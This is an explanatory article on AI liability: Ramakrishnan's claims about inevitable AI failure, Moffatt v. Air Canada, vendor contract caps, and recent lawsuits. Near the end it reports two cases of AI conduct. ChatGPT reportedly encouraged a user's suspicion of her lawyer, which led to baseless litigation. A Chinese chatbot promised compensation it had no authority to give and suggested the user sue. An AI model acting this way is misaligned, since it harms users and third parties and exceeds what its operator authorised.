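# Karthik Ramakrishnan on who bears liability when AI systems fail

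## Who Ramakrishnan is and why he expects AI systems to fail

Karthik Ramakrishnan is the co-founder and chief executive of Armilla AI, a Toronto company that sells insurance against the failure of AI systems. When a chatbot misinforms a customer, or an automated process pays out the wrong sum, somebody loses money, and several companies may have had a hand in the system that went wrong. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm caused to someone else, and courts have decided few cases on how it applies to AI. Ramakrishnan comes to the subject from the technology business. (Readers of the legal literature will also meet Ketan Ramakrishnan, a different man, who wrote a law-review article on the liability of companies that develop and release large AI models.)

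Ramakrishnan earns money from the risk he describes, because Armilla can sell more insurance when companies expect their AI to fail and worry about paying for it. His claims may still be right, but his financial interest is a reason to check each one.

### From testing AI to insuring it

Worth's *Karthik Ramakrishnan*, a short magazine profile, describes him as a four-time founder with two decades in technology, including time at the consultancy Deloitte and executive and advisory roles at AI companies such as Element AI and Perpetua Labs. In *Insurance for AI?*, an interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society, he told Drabik that he spent 2017 to 2019 building AI applications for various industries with Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI. Clients kept objecting that the systems made errors, and asked how they could hand control to machines that were flawed from the start. Ramakrishnan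 had never considered insurance, but friends in the trade told him that if businesses automated as much as he expected, insurers would have to rethink how they assessed those businesses, because the losses might look the same from outside but come from a different source.

Before moving into insurance, Armilla spent its first years after 2020 testing other companies' AI systems for accuracy, robustness and fairness. It reports more than 500 such evaluations. It turned to insurance in 2023 at Lloyd's Lab, a ten-week accelerator programme at Lloyd's of London, the market where groups of investors called syndicates take on insurance risks. An early version of the Lloyd's profile page *Armilla AI* describes an auditing firm "looking to become" an insurance agent and lists two products Armilla designed during the programme, a warranty and a liability policy.

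The warranty reached customers first. Armilla would test a product and guarantee that it would keep performing, with the insurers Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer backing the guarantee. The chief executive of BUDDI AI said in the Armilla launch announcement that the warranty had helped the company sell to hospitals faster. By October 2024, in an interview with The Insurer TV that Armilla (2024) republished, Ramakrishnan was describing Armilla as an insurance business that used its testing to decide which risks to take.

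Also in 2024, Armilla became a Lloyd's coverholder. *Introduction to Lloyd's*, by the British tax authority HMRC, defines a coverholder as a company with delegated authority to enter into insurance contracts on behalf of a syndicate. It acts as the agent of the syndicate's managers, not of the policyholder. In practice, Armilla chooses and prices the risks, and others provide the capital to pay claims. Armilla (2025) announced its first liability policy on 30 April 2025, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Chaucer led the arrangement. Chaucer and Greenlight Re are also investors in Armilla.

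In this position, Ramakrishnan must convince customers that failure is likely enough to be worth insuring, and insurers that it is predictable enough to price. He has spoken to both groups, and told Thaler (2025), in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure without years of claims data*, that Armilla "can project out the probability of that model failing".

### Three companies behind one chatbot

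A shop might put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about refunds. It bought the chatbot from a software company, which built it on a language model that a third company trained. The third company is the model developer. The software company is the vendor, which sells a product or service built on an AI model, its own or another company's. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system with customers, staff or the public. One firm can fill more than one role, as when a model developer sells a finished chatbot itself.

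If the chatbot tells a customer that she has 90 days to return a coat when she has 30, any of the three could have caused the error. The model may have produced a plausible number with no basis. The vendor may have written poor instructions or connected the model to the wrong document. The shop may have forgotten to update its refund policy. The customer has dealt only with the shop and knows nothing about the other two.

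Ramakrishnan thinks that in practice the deployer bears the loss when a vendor's product breaks down. When Armilla raised money in 2024, he said "it's the enterprise that takes the hit", according to Coverager's *Armilla AI Raises $4.5 million*. He was introducing the warranty at the time, so the remark is also a sales pitch to deployers.

### The argument that failure is a matter of time

Ramakrishnan made his sharpest case for expecting failure to Kaustuv Basu of Bloomberg Law. Armilla reposted Basu's article as *Emerging AI Models Challenge Liability Law With Little Precedent* (2025) on 16 April 2025, two weeks before launching its liability policy. Ramakrishnan said that generative AI differs from traditional software because, when a model is asked the same question again, "it will never have the same output, exactly the same output". In Basu's paraphrase, this is because the model is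 approximating the answer. Ramakrishnan therefore concluded that a mistake is "not a matter of if" but of when, and that it happens when the approximation is too far from the accuracy people expected.

Ramakrishnan claims that models approximate, that their outputs always vary, and that mistakes are therefore certain. The second claim is false as he stated it, but the conclusion does not depend on it.

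That models approximate is fair, if loose. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$, the "temperature", is a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and starts again. The procedure does not look up a correct answer unless the vendor has connected the model to a source of facts, and even then the model puts the facts into words by the same method.

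Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer asking for a refund. With invented scores and a temperature of 1, the system has a 63.7% chance of looking up the order, 20.2% of escalating the case, 14.2% of asking a clarifying question and 1.9% of denying the request. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of looking up the order rises to 86.9%, while the chance of denial falls to 0.1%. Two customers who type identical words can therefore get different treatment. But the same figures also count against "never", because at a temperature of 1, two identical requests lead to the same action about 47% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). Long answers match far less often, since every extra token is another chance to diverge.

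A model can answer the same request differently even when the operator switches sampling off, so that the model always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The researchers sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which came back 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

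The answers differed because a server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are nearly tied. When the researchers made the chips add in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were the same.

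Repeatability of this kind used to slow text generation considerably. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, timed one step of generation for 32 simultaneous requests at 19.4 milliseconds on ordinary software and 88.4 with the fixed-order method. Their own system, which pads every batch to the same size, took 32.6. It also makes random sampling repeatable by tying the random numbers to the request, so an operator can reproduce the answer to any one request and still get variety between requests. The guarantee holds only for the same model, settings, hardware and software, so answers can change when a vendor updates any of these.

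Most operators have little reason to make outputs exactly repeatable, because, as *LLM-42* points out, many uses of language models neither need repeatability nor benefit from it. Ramakrishnan's remark therefore reasonably describes what someone usually sees when they ask a commercial chatbot for a long answer twice. It is wrong as a statement about generative models themselves, because the variation comes from how companies choose to run them.

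### The same wrong answer every time

The Feynman test partly undercuts the argument. The answers first split between Queens and New York City, and both are true because Queens is in New York City. Answers can therefore vary without any of them being wrong. A system can also give the same wrong answer every time, which matters more to anyone who might have to pay.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for questions on which a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more at random and checked whether all of them meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of repeated errors held steady or rose slightly. The repeated errors were also hard to detect. A common method, which looks for disagreement among a model's answers,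 scored 0.88 on one Llama model's varying errors and 0.46 on its repeated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Those models are old by now, and newer ones reason at length before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of this reasoning by switching it on and off in two Qwen3 models, over five sets of exam-style questions. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts succeeded fell from 37% to 14% on average. But in all ten comparisons, the remaining wrong answers were more likely to match each other. For the larger model on one mathematics test, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 30% to 49%.

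This is arguably the worse kind of failure for the shop. If the chatbot tells one customer 30 days and the next 90, staff may notice. If it tells every customer 90, nothing looks wrong until the coats come back, and by then many customers have the same complaint. Making the system perfectly repeatable would not prevent this, though it would help in working out afterwards what happened.

Ramakrishnan's conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about variation. It requires only an error rate above zero and a lot of use. If the chatbot gets one conversation in a thousand wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of no errors after $n$ conversations is $0.999^n$, or about 0.7% for 5,000 conversations. Real errors are not independent, as the repeated ones show, but the chatbot will still fail when a customer asks one of the questions that the model gets wrong.

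His description of Armilla's testing suggests a better reason to expect failures than the one he gave Bloomberg Law. In the 2024 Armilla interview, he said that the most important thing to test is robustness, or how a model behaves on data unlike anything in its training, and that a risky model "loses its mind" on such data. Customers will always supply something the testers did not think of, even when the model is fully repeatable.

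"Not if but when" leaves out how often AI systems fail and how badly. A human shop assistant will also make a mistake eventually, and nobody concludes much from that. The phrase applies equally to a chatbot that errs once in a hundred conversations and one that errs once in a million, but they are very different to own or insure. The useful number is the failure rate, which Armilla says it can estimate.

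### Who pays for an error that everyone expected

In the Drabik interview, Ramakrishnan extended the argument to the law, saying that AI's probabilistic design "guarantees occasional failures, raising the question of liability". In his example, an AI adds a zero to a $10,000 insurance claim, and the resulting $100,000 passes through other automated processes. The example shows well how a small error can grow, but it is a poor example of liability because an insurer that overpays by $90,000 has lost its own money and harmed nobody else. The question of liability would arise if the AI dropped a zero and underpaid the claimant, or if the insurer tried to recover the $90,000 from its vendor.

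When the error causes someone else a loss, the usual route to compensation in American law is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Law Week Colorado's *Courts consider* lists its elements as duty, breach, foreseeability and damages. If AI mistakes are certain to happen, foreseeability is easy to show, but the claimant must still prove breach. Lawfare, discussing the developers of the most advanced models, explained that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, but pays for injury or property damage only if it has also been negligent.

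The certainty that AI systems will sometimes fail can even help a defendant. If the chatbots of careful companies also err now and then, a single error is weak evidence of carelessness. But that certainty hurts a company that expected errors and did nothing about them, such as one that let an automated system pay claims of any size without a human check. A court may not need to examine how the model works to decide whether the company was at fault. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where the event alone may be enough to infer fault. A chatbot that misstates a refund deadline is probably a less clear case.

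Foreseeability does not single out one of the three companies either, because the model developer, the vendor and the shop all know that language models make mistakes. Lior thought that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host and deploy the models. In the article on Armilla's site, Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, expected contracts to set the point where "the liability baton gets passed". Ramakrishnan explained in the same article why mistakes will happen, but did not say who should pay for them. He has, however, cited the Air Canada chatbot case, in which the deployer paid.

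## The Air Canada ruling and the liability of the company using the AI

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided on 14 February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia awarded passenger Jake Moffatt C$812.02 because a chatbot on the airline's website had misdescribed a refund policy. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, a law firm's case summary, describes the tribunal as an online body that resolves certain claims of up to C$5,000. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) decided the case from documents and written arguments, without an oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada.

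### The fare, the chatbot and the refused refund

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that passengers who "have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by completing a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the same website, where the airline stated that it did not accept requests after the trip.

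Moffatt booked the outbound flight for C$794.98 and, five days later, the return for C$845.38. Moffatt said that an Air Canada employee had explained by phone, on the day of the first booking, that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee had mentioned claiming the fare afterwards.

Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, well inside the 90 days, and then spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund and offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

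Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) quotes the "separate legal entity" phrase as Air Canada's own argument, but the words are Rivers's summary of a position that the airline never explained.

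### Negligent misrepresentation, element by element

Moffatt did not name a legal basis for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information without reasonable care to someone who relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. Following a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision, he required Moffatt to show that each of five things was more likely true than not.

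The duty of care came from the commercial relationship between a company selling a service and its customer. Any company that deploys AI has that relationship with its own customers, so it is the obvious company to sue.

The statement also had to be untrue, inaccurate or misleading. Air Canada could hardly dispute this, because its policy page contradicted the chatbot and one of its employees had admitted the problem in writing.

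On negligence, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. His reasons were that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

Rivers used much the same reasoning to find that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, because a customer cannot know that one part of a website is right and another wrong. On the question of loss, he accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, and thought that the months Moffatt spent pursuing the refund supported this.

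Air Canada also pointed to the terms of its tariff, the document that sets its conditions for passengers. It did not file the text, so the defence failed for lack of proof.

Rivers measured the damages as the price Moffatt paid minus the price with the bereavement fare. He accepted C$380 as the base fare because Air Canada was best placed to know the actual fare and had not provided it. After adding taxes and charges, he set damages at C$650.88. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the award to C$812.02.

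The sum of those three figures is correct, but the decision makes two addition errors in calculating the damages. The tickets cost C$1,640.36 together, not C$1,630.36, and the reduced outbound price comes to C$464.23, not C$474.23. With both corrected, the damages would be C$670.88, so Moffatt received C$20 too little.

Rivers compensated Moffatt for a loss that followed from bad information. He did not enforce the chatbot's answer as a contract, though press reports often describe the ruling as an order to honour the discount. The two approaches probably lead to the same sum in this case, because Moffatt seems to have qualified for the reduced fare and could have asked for it before travelling. The sums could differ if a chatbot invented a discount that the company never offered. A customer who would have bought at full price anyway would have lost nothing by being misled, and would need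 to argue that the chatbot's promise was binding.

### Was Air Canada careless?

The finding on negligence drew the most pointed criticism. In his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman accepts the general principle and shows that it is old. In 1972, for example, an American appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. But Sookman finds it unfortunate that the decision contains so little about why Air Canada was negligent. The airline had told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot. It could have described how it trained and tested the system, and argued that the answer was wrong but not careless. It also did not appear to rely on any website terms disclaiming liability for the chatbot's mistakes.

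Sookman is right that the reasoning is thin. Both of Rivers's reasons are about what a customer should have to check, which bears more on reliance than on the airline's conduct. The result is still defensible on the facts, because Air Canada published two contradictory statements, one linking to the other, and anyone comparing them would have seen the problem.

That comparison is easy when a chatbot gives answers that staff wrote in advance. A language model composes new answers, and nobody can read them all beforehand, so a court would have to ask what the company tested, which documents it connected to the model and how quickly it acted on complaints. Testing like Armilla's could give the company useful evidence, but it could also hurt its case if the test report listed an error that the company then did not fix.

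Air Canada's chatbot was probably simpler than a generative AI chatbot. An airline spokesperson told the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, for its article *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, that the chatbot dated from before generative AI became available. Sookman later added to his commentary that, if the chatbot did not use AI, the decision affirms old law about programmed computers and offers no insight into AI chatbots. That conclusion goes a little far, because Rivers's point about responsibility for a website doesn't depend on the technology behind it, though his finding on reasonable care is much harder to apply to AI chatbots.

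Ramakrishnan told Bloomberg Law that generative models make mistakes because they approximate. The Air Canada case is a weak example of this, because the airline's chatbot may have been repeating a sentence that somebody had typed in. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, a trade-press article, describes a closer example. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, told a developer that each subscription covered only one device, though no such rule existed. A co-founder corrected the error on Reddit, so the incident doesn't show how a court would have treated it.

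### What Rivers did not decide, and what later courts have done

PYMNTS also writes that the Air Canada ruling "established" companies' liability for what their AI systems say on their behalf. This overstates the ruling. A small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind the courts, and Rivers applied a test under which a careful company can escape liability even when its chatbot is wrong.

Air Canada did not bring whoever built its chatbot into the case, so the tribunal did not consider how the two companies should share the loss, or whether Moffatt could have sued the builder directly. Meghan Bridges, a litigator, told National Magazine that "the big unanswered question" is whether an AI company owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. A year later Lauren Nickerson, a lawyer at the Canadian firm Torys, told Hemmadi (2025), in *Insurance firms want to cash in on the AI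 boom*, that courts had not settled whether the maker of a model or its user is responsible for mistakes, and that the answer would depend on the circumstances.

Reliance may be harder to prove in future cases. Sookman asked in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system when you know such systems can be unreliable. If customers believe Ramakrishnan's message that mistakes are "not a matter of if", a company whose chatbot misleads them has a better defence. But Schneier and Sanders report that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026, rejecting the defences that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. They welcome the result and see the Air Canada case as a potential precedent for a duty of care over the chatbots companies use.

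Another German ruling is closer to Moffatt's situation. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a case in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for its website chatbot, which had allegedly misinformed consumers. The court rejected the practice's defence that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper sees the Canadian and German cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. The Hamm decision is probably the better evidence for that view because it comes from a more senior court than a small-claims tribunal, though it is evidence about German law.

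A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a case with different facts. A user named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI has no legal standing of its own to make binding promises, and that the developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and the law firm Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed.

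Rivers and the Hangzhou court both refused to treat the AI as a legal person. As a result, Air Canada could not shift the blame to its chatbot, and the Chinese developer was not bound by its chatbot's promise. Air Canada was also describing its own fares to its own customer, whereas Liang had asked about a university the developer did not run. For cases where a company's AI misinforms its own customers about its own business, the two rulings give decent support to Ramakrishnan's 2024 remark that "it's the enterprise that takes the hit", but they give weaker support to any wider rule.

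### What Ramakrishnan has said about the ruling

Armilla and journalists have connected the Air Canada case to the company's insurance, but the press coverage that makes this connection includes no opinion from Ramakrishnan on the decision.

In *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, a Financial Times article of 11 May 2025 that Armilla republished, the company said its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the chatbot "was found to have performed worse than expected". The article separately quotes Ramakrishnan on how Armilla assesses the probability that a model will degrade and compensates customers if it does.

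The article explains that a single mistake would not trigger a payment under Armilla's policy, but that a fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% could. If Air Canada's chatbot had contained the same wrong sentence since it went live, its performance would not have fallen, and whether the policy paid would depend on what the insurer had expected of the chatbot at the start.

Two days later Hemmadi, a reporter writing for the Canadian business publication The Logic, mentioned the award and added their own comment that AI insurance could "in theory" have covered it. In *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025), it was Jim Olsen, an executive at the software company ModelOp, who brought up Air Canada.

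Ramakrishnan told Hemmadi, "With an AI system, one error can cascade," which helps explain why an insurer would care about a case worth C$812. The article gives the example of a chatbot that misinforms dozens of shoppers about a returns policy before anyone notices, whereas a team of human staff would be unlikely to all make the same mistake. In the Drabik interview, his example was an extra zero on an insurance claim, an error that grows as it passes from one automated process to the next. The returns-policy error stays the same size but reaches more people, and Moffatt's case could easily have been of this kind. Rivers did not record how many other passengers saw the chatbot's answer in the 89 days between Moffatt's booking and the airline's admission.

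### One award and ten thousand

A single award of C$812.02 is trivial for an insurer, and handling the claim could easily cost more than paying it. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the same wrong answer had reached 10,000 customers, and that each had relied on it and lost what Moffatt lost:

$$10{,}000 \times \text{C\$}650.88 = \text{C\$}6{,}508{,}800$$

That figure leaves out interest, tribunal fees and legal fees. PYMNTS converts Moffatt's full award to about US$570, so 10,000 such awards would come to US$5.7 million. Armilla's website lists limits of up to US$25 million in total for each insured company and US$5 million for each model. The repeated error would therefore cost more than Armilla's maximum limit for one model.

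Repetition also changes the risk when the average loss stays the same. Imagine that each of the 10,000 customers has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong answer. The insurer should expect about 10 claims, worth C$6,509, and will rarely see more than 20. Now imagine instead a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chatbot has a fault which misleads all 10,000. The expected loss is again C$6,509, but the insurer will pay either nothing or C$6.5 million. (A fault in a model that many companies share would spread the same problem across many policies.)

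Most customers would never claim. Moffatt kept a screenshot, argued with the airline for months and then took it to a tribunal, for a few hundred dollars. If 2% of the 10,000 did the same, the awards would total about C$162,000. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers a group of claimants, could bring in many of the rest. Nickerson told Hemmadi that scale is one reason companies face so many class actions over AI. A deployer facing a bill that large from a class action would have a much stronger reason than Air Canada had to pursue the chatbot's supplier.

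## What the company using the AI can recover from developers and vendors

Ramakrishnan has said very little about how the model developer, the vendor and the deployer should divide a loss. His most relevant remark is from 2024, about the enterprise taking the hit. Torys' *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding* (2024) dates the funding announcement behind that remark to 15 February, the day after the Air Canada ruling, so he was probably not responding to the case. He was describing who suffers first and did not address whether the enterprise can recover its money.

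Armilla's marketing goes further. Its product page, *AI Insurance*, lists "Who is liable when AI goes wrong?" among its frequently asked questions. *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025), an unsigned company post, argues that companies that deploy AI are responsible for tools that others built, and that blaming the vendor is no defence. It cites a warning to that effect from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, and the case of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that the FTC banned from using facial recognition for five years.

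The post is mostly right about defences, but a company with no defence to a customer's claim may still have a claim against its supplier. A restaurant that serves bad oysters has to compensate the diner, but can then recover the money from whoever sold it the oysters. The post raises claims against suppliers only in a list of questions for insurance brokers, and two of the answers it hints at, a performance warranty and a separate AI liability policy, are products Armilla sells.

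In the Bloomberg Law article that Armilla reposted, people other than Ramakrishnan addressed the division of responsibility. Graham Ryan, a litigator at Jones Walker, said there were no settled standards for how companies at different points in the chain should behave, and little precedent. Greg Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, said that because nobody can fully explain a model's output, it can be very hard "to identify who actually messed up". Katherine Forrest expected developers and users to divide responsibility by contract.

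### What a contract lets the deployer recover

A deployer can first turn to its contract with the vendor. The vendor may have given a warranty about the product, such as a promised level of accuracy, or an indemnity, which covers the deployer's losses or legal claims. Forrest and a colleague explain in a Paul, Weiss podcast that an indemnity can mean paying damages, taking over the defence of a claim or paying legal fees, and that lawyers can write more or less anything into it. A liability cap limits the total amount owed, whatever the vendor has promised elsewhere.

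Under standard terms, the company using the AI can usually recover little. According to tianpan.co (2026), a personal technology blog, model developers typically cap damages at about the last twelve months of fees and exclude liability for the accuracy of outputs. A vendor that builds on the model can pass those exclusions on to its customers, or it can promise them more than the developer promised it and cover the difference itself. State of AI, an anonymous website, cites Jones Walker as finding that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability at monthly or annual subscription fees. That figure is second-hand, so it is best treated as rough.

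Suppose a shop pays its chatbot vendor $5,000 a month, and the vendor's cap is twelve months of fees, or $60,000. The chatbot misstates the refund policy to thousands of people, and the shop ends up owing them $500,000. If the vendor broke the contract and pays the full cap, the shop still bears

$$\$500{,}000 - \$60{,}000 = \$440{,}000$$

The outcome depends heavily on the terms:

| Terms in the vendor's contract | Most the vendor pays | Left with the shop |
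|---|---:|---:|
| No promise that answers will be accurate | $0 | $500,000 |
| Accuracy promise, capped at one year's fees | $60,000 | $440,000 |
| Accuracy promise, capped at three years' fees | $180,000 | $320,000 |
| Uncapped indemnity that covers wrong answers | $500,000 | $0 |

The vendor faces the same kind of cap when it tries to recover from the model developer. If it paid the developer $12,000 over the year for the shop's share of the traffic, and the developer's cap is also twelve months of fees, the vendor can recover at most $12,000 of its $60,000. The shop then bears 88% of the loss, the vendor 9.6% and the developer 2.4%, even if the fault was in the model.

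*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed some uncapped indemnities in its prospectus. But an indemnity covers only the claims it names. The law firm Fenwick advises companies to distinguish claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property from claims that it was biased or harmful. An uncapped indemnity against copyright claims would pay nothing towards the shop's $500,000.

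Armilla's original warranty would not have covered the shop's full loss either. Coverager reported that it refunded the licence fee if a product missed its promised performance. The shop would have got back $60,000, the same as the vendor's cap. When the warranty launched, VentureBeat pointed out that it was not liability insurance. Ramakrishnan was right about who bears the loss, but the warranty he was selling at the time would have left most of it with the shop.

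### What deployers can negotiate

Larger customers can get better terms. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (September 2026), a law firm's guide to contracts for work that a vendor produces using AI, found no settled market approach. Broad disclaimers remain common for standardised AI products, but sophisticated customers increasingly ask for accuracy standards, testing and human checks. The firm recommends assigning each risk to the party that controls it. The vendor would be responsible for meeting the specification and testing the work, and the customer for the data it supplies, any changes it makes and any human review it agreed to carry out.

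In the shop's case, the vendor would pay if it had connected the model to the wrong document, and the shop would bear the loss if it had forgotten to update its refund policy. If the model had made up a plausible number, liability would depend on what accuracy the vendor had promised. This division is sensible, but it works only if the two companies can find out what went wrong, which is the difficulty Smith described. A deployer would do well to insist on access to the vendor's logs as well as a higher cap.

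Morgan Lewis also suggests keeping ordinary defects under the general liability cap, with correction or a second attempt as the first remedy. Correcting a chatbot helps future customers but not those it has already misled. Separate, higher caps can apply to matters such as data protection and regulatory violations.

Grant Worden, a partner at Torys, gave Hemmadi the same advice, to negotiate protections into contracts with technology suppliers. A bank can do that, but a small shop that buys a chatbot with a credit card will usually have to accept the standard terms. Even if a vendor promises generous compensation, the customer can recover only what the vendor can pay. Armilla's marketing page *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* raises the reasonable question of whether a vendor's technology errors and omissions policy excludes the indemnities the vendor has given to customers.

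### Suing the vendor or the model developer directly

A cap binds the companies that agreed to it. The shop's customer never signed the vendor's contract, so she could in principle sue the vendor or the model developer for her full loss. If she succeeded, the shop might pay less or nothing.

The company would need a legal basis to recover from a vendor or developer. Steep wrote in *Unlimited Liability* that, as of early 2026, the law did not generally make AI vendors automatically liable for wrong outputs. A negligence claim would require the vendor to have owed the company a duty of care. Courts have sometimes found that technology suppliers owe such a duty. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a ruling after a data breach that the consultancy Accenture owed a duty of care to customers of the hotel chain Marriott, largely because Accenture had been closely involved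 in running the compromised systems. A vendor that hosts and maintains a shop's chatbot is in a similar position, while a developer that only supplies the model is less involved in running the system.

Under product liability law, a claimant who shows that a product was defective may not have to prove carelessness, but the rules differ among American states, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The IAPP also notes that a vendor is less likely to be liable if its client substantially modified the software or if the defect came from the client's specifications.

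The larger obstacle for the shop is that its loss was purely financial. Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally refuse to award damages for such losses in negligence or product liability cases, and leave businesses to the contracts they signed. There are exceptions, including one in many states for negligent misrepresentation. Still, a shop that has lost $440,000 because of a cap will find it hard to recover the money by suing the same vendor in tort.

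### Garcia, Mobley and Nippon Life

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, and Google, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component supplier. A month earlier, Ryan had told Bloomberg Law that it was unsettled whether AI systems are products. It remains unsettled because the ruling came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, before a jury had decided whether the app was defective or an appeal court had reviewed the judge's reasoning.

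*Mobley v. Workday* bears more closely on how liability is divided between vendor and deployer. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and alleges that the software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to sue Workday as an "agent" of the employers, because he alleged that they had given Workday part of the job of rejecting candidates. She decided only that the case could continue, not that Workday was liable, although an article on Mondaq, a site for law firms' commentary, describes the ruling as holding an AI vendor directly liable.

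In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. State of AI calls this a nationwide class action, but it was a collective action, which people must opt into, and its certification was preliminary, so the judge can later undo it. Neither ruling found that Workday's software discriminated.

The agency argument depends on the wording of employment discrimination statutes, which define an employer to include its agents. No similar statute covers wrong answers about refunds. An early ruling against a vendor also may not lead to liability. The IAPP cites a 2019 decision that CoreLogic, a vendor of tenant-screening software, was subject to the same housing discrimination law as its landlord customers. After a trial in 2023, the same court ruled for CoreLogic on the housing discrimination claims.

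In the newest of the three cases, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in Chicago in March 2026. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* sets out the facts. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer and later suspected that her lawyer had misled her. She uploaded his letters to ChatGPT, which encouraged her suspicion. She fired him, tried to reopen the settlement and filed dozens of motions that courts found had no legitimate legal purpose. Nippon Life is seeking $10.3 million and alleges that OpenAI interfered with its settlement contract, abused the court process and practised law without a licence.

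OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer, according to The Law Reporters, and that the insurer should pursue the people who misuse the chatbot, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The judge had not ruled when JetStream Security wrote about the case in mid-2026.

The Stanford essay proposes treating the case as one about product design. It argues that suing over what a chatbot said invites litigation over every conversation, whereas a court could decide once whether OpenAI should have built the system to refuse to give tailored legal conclusions. A manufacturer also cannot use a disclaimer to escape liability for a dangerous design. The essay acknowledges that no court has adopted this approach in this setting. The economic loss rule would be another obstacle, since Nippon Life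 lost money but suffered no injury.

Of the three cases, only Workday's involves a vendor whose product other companies deployed. Character Technologies and OpenAI ran their own chatbots for the public, so each was both vendor and deployer. None of the cases involves a deployer trying to recover money from its supplier, which is the claim the shop would bring.

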